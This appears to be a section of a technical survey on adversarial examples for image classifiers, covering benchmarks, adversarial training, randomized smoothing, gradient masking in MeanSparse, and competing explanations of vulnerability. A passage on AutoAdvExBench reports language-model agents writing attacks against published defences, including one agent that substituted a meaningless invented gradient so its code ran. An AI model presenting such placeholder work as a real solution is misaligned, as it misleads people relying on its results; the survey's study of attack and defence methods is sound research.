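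A defender can fit a model to a fixed procedure, by accident or on purpose, so RobustBench limits the defences it accepts. These defences must generally have non-zero gradients, use no randomness and contain no optimisation loop. The rules correspond closely to the three kinds of masking that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described. The leaderboard also marks entries for which AutoAttack seems unreliable, and replaces the AutoAttack score when anyone submits a stronger attack.

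AttackBench tests attacks rather than defences. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran more than 100 implementations of gradient-based attacks, in over 800 configurations, against CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, with the same limit on forward and backward passes for each. For every model, they combined the best result of any attack on each image into one curve of accuracy against perturbation size, then scored each attack by how close its curve came to the combined one. Only a few attacks came consistently close, and several implementations contained faults that worsened their results. A researcher who chooses a suitable attack can therefore still overestimate robustness by using a library that implements it poorly. The combined curve is itself an upper bound on robustness, because an attack that nobody has written yet may do better.

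### Language models that write the attacks

If expert time is the scarce resource, a language model that can write adaptive attacks would let researchers test defences more thoroughly. AutoAdvExBench measures how well language models can write such attacks. Carlini and colleagues searched about 612,000 papers for defences with public code and tried to run 211 of them. Most would not run after a few hours of work, typically because they relied on outdated software. The rest gave 51 implementations from 46 papers. The researchers added 24 defences from a self-study course, which implements published ideas in short, readable code.

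An agent, meaning a language model that can run code and react to the results, receives the defence's code and 1,000 images. It must return altered images within the usual L-infinity budget, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. A defence counts as broken if its robust accuracy is below half its clean accuracy. The agent works in four stages. It runs the defence on an image, makes the defence differentiable, tries FGSM, and then extends FGSM to an iterated attack.

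In the March 2025 version, the best single agent on real defences used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It got 31 of the 51 defences to run correctly and made 22 differentiable. FGSM worked on 13 of these and the iterated attack on 11. In one case the agent replaced a non-differentiable step with an invented gradient, the sum of the pixel values. The code ran, but the gradient was useless for an attack. The agent never found the right repair for masked gradients. Other failures had little to do with adversarial examples. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for TensorFlow 1, because the models kept calling functions that version does not have.

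In the newest results, from the July 2025 conference version, Carlini and colleagues report that a combination of agents broke 37 per cent of the real defences and 87 per cent of the course exercises.

| Agent | Course exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models do about equally well on the exercises, which use tidy code, but the newer one breaks more than twice as many real defences. All of these models are more than a year old, and current ones can probably do better. The highest possible score is below 100 per cent, because some defences really work. Mądry's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network has 87.14 per cent accuracy on unaltered images and 44.04 per cent under attack. It keeps slightly more than half its accuracy, so even a perfect attacker might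 not count as having broken it.

### Adversarial training

Most of the defences that have survived strong attacks are forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: E[ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here θ is the network's weights, and E is the average over training images x with labels y. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the change δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the defender's problem of choosing weights that keep the loss low even under that change.

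Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it with PGD. For each batch of images, the trainer attacks the current network, computes the loss on the altered images, and adjusts the weights to lower it. Regenerating the examples as the weights change matters because a network can learn to resist a fixed set of them and remain vulnerable to others. If the inner attack is too weak, the network may learn to mask its gradients, which lowers the training loss without making the network more robust.

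The inner problem has an exact solution for a linear classifier. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 can lower the two-pixel classifier's score by up to 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7, so the worst case for the image (0.7, 0.6) is a score of 0.3 and a loss of 0.55. The surrogate with the score 5a − 2.5 also gives this image a score of 1.0, so both classifiers have an ordinary loss of 0.31. But the same budget can lower the surrogate's score by only 0.5, so its worst-case loss is 0.47. The surrogate, which ignores b, therefore has the lower adversarial training loss on this image. With an L2 budget the two losses would be equal, since both weight vectors have length 5. Adversarial training teaches a network to resist changes within the norm and budget used in training, and any protection against other changes is a by-product.

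Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) describe the current recipe for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. It runs ten PGD steps of size 2/255 on each batch, so by their count each training iteration takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The loss, TRADES, is the ordinary loss on clean images plus a weighted penalty for differences between the network's predictions on the clean and altered versions. The weight sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Most of the training images come from a generative model, because adversarial training needs far more than CIFAR-10's 50,000 real training images.

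### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee that no future attack can overturn. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, built a new classifier from an existing one. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, asks the existing classifier for a label, repeats this many times and returns the most frequent answer. If the top class has probability p under the noise, and p is above one half, then no change with an L2 norm below

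R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.64.

The proof bounds how quickly p can fall as the attacker changes the image. For a given p, the worst possible classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. A change of length r therefore leaves the top class with a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). With the numbers above, a change of length 0.4 leaves it with at least Φ(0.48), or 68 per cent. At a length of 0.64, the guarantee falls to 50 per cent, and another class could be equally likely.

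The two-pixel classifier has a flat boundary, so the certificate is exact. Noise with σ = 0.5 spreads the score of (0.7, 0.6) around 1.0 with a standard deviation of 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. The label is positive with probability Φ(1.0/2.5) = Φ(0.4), or about 66 per cent. The certified radius is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which is the true distance to the boundary.

For a deep network, p has to be estimated from samples, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. Even if all 100,000 samples agree, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ when the allowed chance of error is 0.1 per cent. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified 49 per cent of test images against L2 changes of up to 0.5.

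The guarantee is much weaker in L-infinity. An L-infinity change of ε can have an L2 norm as large as ε√d, where d is the number of pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, so a radius of 0.64 covers L-infinity changes of up to just under 3/255. Covering 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74, and with σ = 0.5 the existing classifier would have to give the same answer on 99.975 per cent of the noisy copies. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, 0.64 covers less than half of one step on the 0-255 scale. This is why certified and attacked accuracies are hard to compare directly, and why the L-infinity leaderboards consist mainly of adversarially trained networks.

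### Scores on RobustBench

The CIFAR-10 scores below come from an April 2026 copy of RobustBench (Croce and colleagues). A May 2026 copy, which also covers ImageNet, has the same CIFAR-10 leaders.

| Data and L-infinity budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard network | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
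| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | best listed in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50 million synthetic images, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | leader | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | standard ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | adversarially trained ResNet-50, 2019 | 62.56% | 29.22% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | leader (MIMIR, Swin-L) | 78.62% | 59.68% |

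An undefended network that labels almost 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly labels none correctly under attack. Adversarial training recovers much of the lost accuracy, and the gains since 2018 have come with more data and larger networks. The best model still loses 20 percentage points of accuracy when pixel values change by at most 8 steps out of 255. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the best model loses almost 33 points.

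The perturbation limit for ImageNet models is half that for CIFAR-10 models, so their scores are not directly comparable. The order of the top ImageNet models means little because the first leads the second by only 0.12 percentage points, which is 6 images if the test set has 5,000, as in RobustBench's example.

Progress has also slowed. The CIFAR-10 record rose by about 22 points between Mądry's model and late 2020, and by about 8 in the next four years. None of the listed models is more recent than 2024. The leaderboard doesn't show whether researchers have reached a limit or moved on to other problems.

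A classifier that is robust within a norm ball may not be robust to other changes. Croce and colleagues found that a standard network correctly labelled 74.4 per cent of CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks correctly labelled between 22.0 and 38.8 per cent. Fog is a particularly bad case, and adversarial training does help on average across many types of corruption.

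### MeanSparse under a fitted attack

The second model on the CIFAR-10 list, which uses MeanSparse, shows how a small gain can disappear. MeanSparse is an operator that a developer inserts into an adversarially trained network. It replaces feature values close to their average with the average and leaves the others alone, which is meant to erase an attacker's small changes to the features. When its developers added it to the model that leads the table, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 73.71 to 75.28 per cent.

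But the operator is flat around the average, so the gradient there is zero. It is the same problem as rounding in the two-pixel example. When evaluators ran both versions of APGD with BPDA, which sends the gradient past the operator, robust accuracy dropped to 73.10 per cent. That is 0.61 points, or 61 of 10,000 test images, below the model without MeanSparse. The same happened in two other cases on RobustBench:

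| Network and data | Without MeanSparse | With it, AutoAttack | With it, fitted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to MeanSparse because the networks without it did not face an attack fitted to them. But those networks have no flat operator to get around, and AutoAttack was built for ordinary networks like them. There is no good evidence that MeanSparse improves robustness in these three cases. The correction is much smaller than the collapse of earlier defences because the underlying network is robust. But improvements at the top of the table are now typically one or two points, and masking can produce a difference of that size.

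### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy but not the accuracy a standard model would reach on the same images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculated the difference between the two for 186 models on RobustBench. The table gives mean differences in percentage points.

| Data and budget | All models, against the best standard model | All models, against the same or a similar architecture | Ten most robust, against the best standard model |
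|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | −12.01 | −7.59 | −5.85 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | −7.71 | −3.50 | −5.70 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | −29.47 | −17.47 | −21.21 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | −17.88 | −8.52 | −13.06 |

Comparing models of the same architecture shows the effect of adversarial training better than comparing with the best standard model. On ImageNet, the best standard model is CoCa, which reaches 91.0 per cent, but it is a foundation model for images and text, and much of its lead has nothing to do with robustness. The matched figures are still rough, because for 94 of the models Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact architecture and used a related one. On CIFAR-100, restricting the comparison to exact matches reduces the gap from 17.47 to 13.96 points.

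The loss in clean accuracy also depends on which robust model one picks. The CIFAR-10 leader is 5.8 points behind the best standard model, but only 1.1 behind the standard network on RobustBench. The second figure understates the loss, because the leader is a larger network trained on 300 million synthetic images. Some models combine a robust network with a standard one and reach 95.23 per cent clean accuracy, but lose about 5.7 points of robust accuracy. At the other extreme, the network with the provable guarantee is 54.77 points behind the best standard model.

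A caption in *VanillaBench* wrongly gives 64 per cent as the maximum clean accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 models, although the average in its tables is 87.49 per cent. The paper also ranks MeanSparse first in every category, using scores from before the fitted attacks. It reports 62.12 per cent robust accuracy for MeanSparse on ImageNet, but RobustBench now lists 58.92 per cent, in third place. These scores affect the paper's clean-accuracy differences only through the choice of the ten most robust models.

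### Scaling laws and a plateau near 90 per cent

Since more data and larger networks have raised the scores so far, Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this could go. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. The images came from seven generators of different quality. Quality was measured by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images, which was 35.54 for the worst generator and 1.65 for the best. They then fitted a formula for the loss:

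L = A/N^α + B(1 + FID)^ζ / D^β + E(1 + FID)^ε

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants fitted to the results (this ε is not the perturbation budget). The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. The last term remains however large the network and training set become, and only better images can reduce it. With perfect images, the FID is 0 and the remaining loss is E.

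The fits also show how to divide additional computation between a larger network and more images. With good synthetic images, the best use of ten times the computation is to train a network about 3.6 times as large on 2.7 times as many images. With poor images, the network should be 5.4 times as large and the dataset only 1.9 times as large, because the network learns less from additional poor images. Bartoldson and colleagues followed such rules to match the previous record with 20 per cent less training computation, then used more computation to set the current record.

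Their formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90 per cent. Getting there would require about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited perfect data. That would take 25,000 of the best processors of 2024 roughly 3,000 years, and is close to a billion times what the record model used. The prediction extrapolates a long way from one family of networks and one training method, and a better method could follow a different curve. Still, it is decent evidence that scaling up the present approach won't solve the problem alone.

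Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best model. They estimate that people would reach only about 90 per cent accuracy on the attacked test set, because the original label no longer fits roughly 10 per cent of the images. In one example, a picture labelled "horse" had changed so much that people disagreed with the label. The attack had stayed within 8/255, so the assumption that an attack leaves the true class unchanged fails more often at this budget than one would expect from the earlier finding that people are reliably misled at 25/255.

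One reason may be that the attacked network was robust. The changes that fool an adversarially trained network tend to resemble real features of another class, so they are more likely to affect people too. AutoAttack makes new images for each model, and a standard network would probably yield fewer invalid ones. The study was also small, and CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so people have little detail to judge by.

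If the estimate is right, a classifier that judged every altered image as people do would score about 90 per cent, not 100. Robust accuracy is still an upper bound on the share of images whose label the model keeps throughout the norm ball, but keeping the label is not always correct. The best available classifier gets 26 per cent of images wrong under attack, and more than a third of those may no longer fit their label. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that attacks should produce only images that still fit the original class. That would remove about 10 points from the apparent gap, leaving 16 points of images that people still recognise but the classifier gets wrong.

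## Why good classifiers remain easy to fool

Researchers do not agree on why a network that labels almost every ordinary photograph correctly fails when pixel values change by a few steps out of 255. Proposed explanations start from the arithmetic inside the network, the training data, the geometry of high-dimensional space, or the way a network stores what it has learned. Several of these can be true at once, so evidence for one counts against another only where their predictions differ.

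### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed FGSM's success to networks behaving almost linearly. The attack moves a linear score by the budget times the sum of the absolute weights. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a budget of 8/255 can move the score by about 96 times the mean absolute weight, even though each value contributes very little. Random noise moves the score much less because its effects mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same size, changing every value by 8/255 in a random direction typically moves the score by 1.7 times that size. Choosing the direction of each change makes the shift √3,072, or about 55, times larger.

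Iterated attacks work better than one-step attacks, although the two should work about equally well on a nearly linear network. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) takes this as a sign that local curvature matters too.

A large number of inputs is also not enough to make a linear classifier vulnerable. Suppose someone enlarges the two-pixel image so that each pixel becomes 100 identical ones. A classifier with weights of 0.03 and 0.04 on the copies gives the same labels as before. It has 200 inputs instead of 2, but the absolute weights still add up to 7, so the smallest successful L-infinity budget for (0.7, 0.6) is still 0.143. Linearity explains how small changes add up, but not why training produces large weights in directions that hardly matter for ordinary images.

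Tanay and Griffin, whose 2016 paper Salvatore and colleagues cite against the linear account, proposed that the decision boundary is tilted, so that it separates ordinary images correctly but runs close to them in directions in which they barely vary. Suppose that in every ordinary two-pixel image a equals b, and that the image is positive if both are above 0.5. The classifier 3a + 4b − 3.5 and the tilted classifier −20a + 27b − 3.5 both label all of these images correctly. Both scores reduce to 7a − 3.5 when a = b, so no test on ordinary images would distinguish the two classifiers. Both give (0.7, 0.7) a score of 1.4, but at that point the first withstands L-infinity changes of up to 1.4/7 = 0.2, while the tilted one withstands only 1.4/47, or about 0.03.

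### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

Training may also give weight to a fragile direction because that direction can help predict the label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. A non-robust feature is useful on unaltered images but not under attack.

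In a simple example, images have two pixels, a and b, whose values are measured from the midpoint between two classes. In positive images, a averages +0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, while b averages +0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.01. Negative images have the opposite averages. Each pixel alone gives 84 per cent accuracy, and the best classifier uses both, with the score 10a + 100b. It gives b ten times the weight because b varies so little that even a tiny difference is good evidence of the class. But an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.02 can reverse the average of b while hardly affecting a.

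| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a change of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 10a + 100b | 92% | 44% |
| 10a | 84% | 79% |

Ilyas and colleagues analyse a general version of this case, in which the data come from two Gaussian distributions, and prove that vulnerability comes from a mismatch between two measures of distance. The attacker's norm treats all directions alike, but the best classifier is most sensitive in the directions where the data vary least.

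To test whether real networks use such features, they trained a network on images whose labels looked wrong. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they chose another class, used an ordinary network to compute a small adversarial perturbation towards that class, and gave the altered image that class as its label. A picture that people still see as a cat might now carry the label "deer". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

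| Training images | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| altered, with randomly chosen labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| altered, with one fixed wrong label per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. With random labels, what people see in the pictures has almost nothing to do with the label, so the network must have learned mainly from the perturbations. The fixed wrong labels are a harder test, because if every cat has the label "deer", a network that learned the visible shapes would call cats deer in the test images too and get nearly everything wrong. The network trained on these labels still got 43.7 per cent right. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and obtained 62.0 per cent with random labels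 and 33.4 per cent with fixed ones.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, a comment on the experiment, suggests that the altered images may simply pass on the first network's behaviour, as happens when a developer distils one network into another. Ilyas and colleagues reply that the result also holds when the second network has a different architecture, so it can't be a copy of the weights. They argue that the images must transfer features, and that the perturbations could not teach useful features unless they contained some.

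Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. They started from an unrelated photograph and adjusted its pixels until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to a given training image. They then gave the photograph that image's label. An ordinary network trained on these pictures gained some robustness without seeing any adversarial examples. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, robust accuracy at 3/255 rose from 3.7 to 42.2 per cent. At 8/255 it was 2.0 per cent, compared with 61.6 per cent for adversarial training.

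Crawford and colleagues think this shortfall arose because the filtering failed, rather than because robust features are not enough for robustness. Most of the successful attacks at 8/255 also changed the predictions of other networks trained on the same filtered images, which suggests that the attacks used patterns in the data. When the researchers repeated the filtering with one of these networks as the guide, the new images looked like those made from an ordinary network. A robust pattern can contain fragile parts that are useful by themselves, and a network can learn to use them again through ordinary training.

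### Adversarial examples that are only bugs

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also fool a network without using any feature that another network would learn. He attacked one CIFAR-10 network while ten others, trained from different random starts, had to keep giving the correct label. At each step the attack lowered the sum

L(f, x′, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

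where f is the target, t is the wrong class, y is the correct class and the fᵢ are the ten other networks. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the attack reached the chosen class on 98.6 per cent of images, nearly as often as ordinary PGD. But only 0.8 per cent of its examples fooled a newly trained network in the same way, compared with 52.1 per cent for PGD.

Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with fixed wrong labels. A network trained on PGD examples classified 23.7 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, while one trained on Nakkiran's own examples classified 2.5 per cent correctly. The second network had learned to match visible shapes to the wrong labels. Crawford and colleagues found the same failure, with accuracy of 7.8 per cent for fixed labels and 11.3 per cent for random ones.

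Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile features. Every image is all black or all white, with slight noise that leaves pixel values near −1 or +1, and 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand any change of up to 0.9 to each value. He trained a deep network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9 per cent of them, including those with wrong labels. A change of 0.01 was then enough to make the network misclassify nearly every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust, so the vulnerability came from memorising the wrong labels.

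Ilyas and colleagues accept these results. They never claimed that features are the only cause, and they point out that fixing every bug would still leave the fragile features in the data. Nakkiran's examples also fit their explanation of transfer, since the perturbations that don't transfer are the ones from which another network learns nothing.

The definition of a non-robust feature is harder to defend. Nakkiran calls it vacuous, because for every robust feature there is a fragile one that agrees with it on all the data. In the tilted classifier, for example, the score −20a + 27b − 3.5 is useful on ordinary images only because it contains the robust sum of the two pixels. Its fragility comes from their difference, which is unrelated to the class. The score meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, but it works like a bug. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition admits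 such combinations, and they rely on the experiment to rule them out, because another network could not learn to classify from perturbations that only exploited a meaningless difference.

The extent to which an ordinary attack relies on bugs depends on the budget. Crawford and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starts and compared these networks' average prediction for each image before and after the attack. They counted an example as a bug of the attacked network if this average hardly changed. The table uses their loosest cut-off, a change of less than a tenth of the usual difference between clean images of the two classes.

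| CIFAR-10 network and budget | Robust accuracy | Bugs among successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Standard, 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| Standard, 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially trained, 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarially trained, 16/255 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| Adversarially trained, 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

At the usual budget of 8/255, PGD fools a standard network almost entirely through patterns that other networks share. Against the adversarially trained network, more than a third of its successful attacks at the same budget are bugs. The measure probably undercounts bugs, because it counts any flaw shared by all five networks as a feature of the data.

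Bugs and features also respond to different training methods. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights around which the loss stays low, reduced the share of bugs at 3/255 from 39.6 to 16.2 per cent. But it left the average L-infinity change needed to alter the features at 0.013, while adversarial training raised that average to 0.051.

### Room for errors in high dimensions

Another family of explanations attributes adversarial examples to geometry. In a space with thousands of dimensions, even rare errors can lie close to almost every image. Suppose that images follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ in each of 3,072 independent directions, and that a classifier gets 1 per cent of them wrong. These errors are as far as possible from the other images when they all lie on one side of a flat boundary. Even then, half of the images are within 2.33σ of an error,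 while two randomly chosen images are about 78σ apart. If the classifier made one error in a million, the distance would grow only to 4.75σ.

Salvatore and colleagues cite several results showing that, under certain assumptions about the data, every classifier that makes errors has errors close to most inputs, however it was trained. Gilmer and colleagues proved this in *Adversarial Spheres* for a classifier that has to tell two concentric spheres apart. Shafahi and colleagues assume that no class is packed too densely into a small part of the space of possible images. Fawzi and colleagues assume that a smooth generator turns Gaussian noise into images.

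Natural photographs fill much less of the space. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the images in one CIFAR-10 class vary mainly along about 10 effective directions. With 10 independent directions instead of 3,072, two typical images are only 4.5σ apart, so a change of 2.33σ is more than half the distance between them and is not small. The number of pixels doesn't determine vulnerability by itself, for the same reason that enlarging the two-pixel image made no difference.

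The theorems also apply to people, because people make errors too. If the theorems' premises held for photographs at the usual perturbation budgets, people would be about as easy to fool as networks, but they are not. Filtering the training data is a second counterexample, because it made networks more robust to perturbations of 3/255 without changing the number of dimensions.

The related idea that networks fail in the empty space around natural images, where training gives them no examples, can't be the whole explanation either. According to Salvatore and colleagues, Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples even when the changes kept an image within the range of natural variation.

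### Too few images and the price of accuracy

Learning to be robust may take more data than learning to be accurate. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for certain Gaussian data, the number of training images needed for robustness grows at least in proportion to √d, where d is the number of pixel values.

A simplified example shows how a classifier can be accurate but easy to fool. In this example, each of 3,072 values averages +1 in positive images and −1 in negative ones, with a standard deviation of 5, and the classifier uses the values of one positive image as its weights. Each weight is mostly noise, but the effects of that noise largely cancel when the classifier scores a new image, so accuracy on unaltered images is about 98 per cent. An attacker who can change each value by 0.5 can choose the direction of each change according to the sign of its weight. The effects of the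 noise then add up, and accuracy falls to about 1 per cent. If the weights are instead the average of 100 positive images, most of the noise disappears, and accuracy is close to 100 per cent with or without the attack.

The benchmark gains from millions of synthetic images fit this explanation, as does the damage that wrong labels do in Nakkiran's black-and-white task. But the scaling laws for CIFAR-10 predict that the gains from more images will level off before the problem is solved, which suggests that lack of data is not the only cause. The experiment with altered images also shows that networks learn fragile patterns that still help classify new photographs. Because these patterns remain useful on additional data, training on more of it does not discourage the network from relying on them.

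Tsipras and colleagues argued that making a classifier robust can then lower its accuracy, however much data there is. In the example with 10a + 100b, ignoring b raises accuracy under attack from 44 to 79 per cent but lowers clean accuracy from 92 to 84 per cent. More data would not change this, because b carries information about the correct label. Robust models on RobustBench also have lower clean accuracy.

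Accuracy and robustness do not always conflict, however. Ilyas and colleagues describe similar data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds the one that is both accurate and robust. The tilted classifier shows how this can happen: 3a + 4b − 3.5 is much more robust and just as accurate. It is not known whether photographs resemble this case or the one where robustness reduces accuracy. But people can recognise both clean and slightly altered pictures, so robustness may require giving up less accuracy than current networks lose.

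### More features than dimensions

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) look for the cause in superposition, which occurs when a network layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features can't all be at right angles to one another, so activating one slightly activates others. This interference is usually harmless because few features are active in any one image, and the network can learn to ignore weak signals.

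An attacker can make the interference add up. Suppose that 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, and that the attacker can change any one feature by at most 0.1. Changing the target feature alone raises it by 0.1. Changing the other 50 as well adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, for a total of 0.6. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear account, but here the many small weights arise because the network has packed unrelated features into overlapping directions.

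To test this, Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. A network can store more features when each is rarely active, so they varied how often the features were active across 30 networks. Vulnerability to adversarial examples rose with the number of features per dimension. They then trained similar networks on adversarial examples. This made the networks less vulnerable and reduced the number of features per dimension, so in these toy models each quantity affects the other.

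The amount of superposition only partly determines robustness. Vulnerability dropped when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their number of features would suggest. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the features' arrangement also matters.

The evidence for real networks is indirect. Nobody can count the features of an image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned features. The autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately for more robust ResNet-18 networks, which suggests that these networks have less superposition. In the last stage of a network, images altered with PGD activated 351 features on average, compared with 126 for clean images. But a robust network might also be easier to reconstruct because it keeps less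 information about each picture, in which case superposition would fall as a by-product of robustness. Gorton and Lewis say they have no way to change superposition directly in a real network, so they can't tell how much of the vulnerability it causes.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this account with non-robust features. Elimadi used the same kind of toy model but multiplied the values of 30 of the 100 features by 6 to make them strong, and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them weak. After adversarial training, the network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity level he tested. A network with ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of those levels.

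The size of the attack makes this result less surprising. The attack could change the input by up to a tenth of its average length, which comes almost entirely from the strong features. When each feature is active a tenth of the time, that limit is about 1.0, five times the largest value a weak feature can have. The attack could therefore swamp any weak feature, so keeping the weak features would have helped the network little. The experiment shows that dropping fragile features lowers superposition, but the set-up nearly fixed in advance which features the network would drop. These networks also reconstruct their inputs rather than classify them.

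The link between robustness and superposition may not always hold either. According to *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), networks with ample capacity for a simple task can respond to adversarial training by representing more features.

### Class regions that fill the space

Salvatore and colleagues propose that adversarial examples exist because networks assign far too much of image space to each class. They study the set of all images that a network assigns to one class, such as "cat", with a probability above 0.9. If this set reaches almost every part of image space, any picture of a dog is close to an image that the network classifies as "cat".

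To sample the set, they start from an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly change its pixels to raise the probability of "cat", until it passes 0.9. They collect many such images and measure how far the collection spreads in each direction. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances along its principal directions, which are at right angles to one another. The participation ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

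The participation ratio gives the effective number of directions in which the samples vary. With two directions of equal variance, the ratio is 2. With variances of 9 and 1, it is 100/82, or about 1.2, because most of the variation is in one direction.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the ratio is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it is above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. Most of the sampled images look like noise to people. With CLIP, a string of random letters had as large a region as "a photo of a bedroom".

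The researchers then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The more robust networks tended to have lower ratios, down to about 250 for the best, and the sampling had to move further from the starting noise to reach their class regions. In the most robust networks, people could recognise samples from a few classes with especially low ratios. One network with 71.07 per cent robust accuracy produced recognisable horses (ratio 140), dogs (133) and deer (80).

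The match is weak in some cases. A network with 43.21 per cent robust accuracy had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, depending on the class. It had more than half of the best network's robustness, but some of its class regions still spread in nearly every direction.

The sampling method probably inflates the difference between networks and natural images. Uniform noise has a participation ratio of 3,072, and a standard network needs only a tiny change to classify noise as a cat with confidence, so the finished samples are still almost entirely the original noise. If the sampling had started from photographs of other classes and moved each by an equally small amount, the samples would have kept most of the photographs' variation, and the ratio might have been much closer to 10. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the sampling from natural images and found distances that agreed well with those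 from noise, which supports their results on distance but not the figure of 3,060.

The ratio and the distance are therefore not independent evidence. A shorter path to the class region leaves more of the noise intact, which gives a higher ratio.

The figure can also mislead as a measure of dimension or volume. A network's probabilities change continuously with the pixels, so any image above the 0.9 threshold has a small ball of images around it that are above it too. Strictly speaking, the region therefore has 3,072 dimensions for every network, however robust. A high participation ratio doesn't imply a large volume either, since a tiny ball around a single picture also has a ratio of 3,072. The samples do show that a standard network's class regions come close to almost any noise image.

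The threshold also affects standard and robust networks differently. When they classify a test image correctly, standard networks often assign the correct class a probability of 95 per cent or more, while robust networks assign it only 60 to 70 per cent. For a robust network, a typical test image therefore lies outside the region that represents its class. Setting the threshold relative to each network's usual confidence would make the comparison fairer and might narrow the gap between them.

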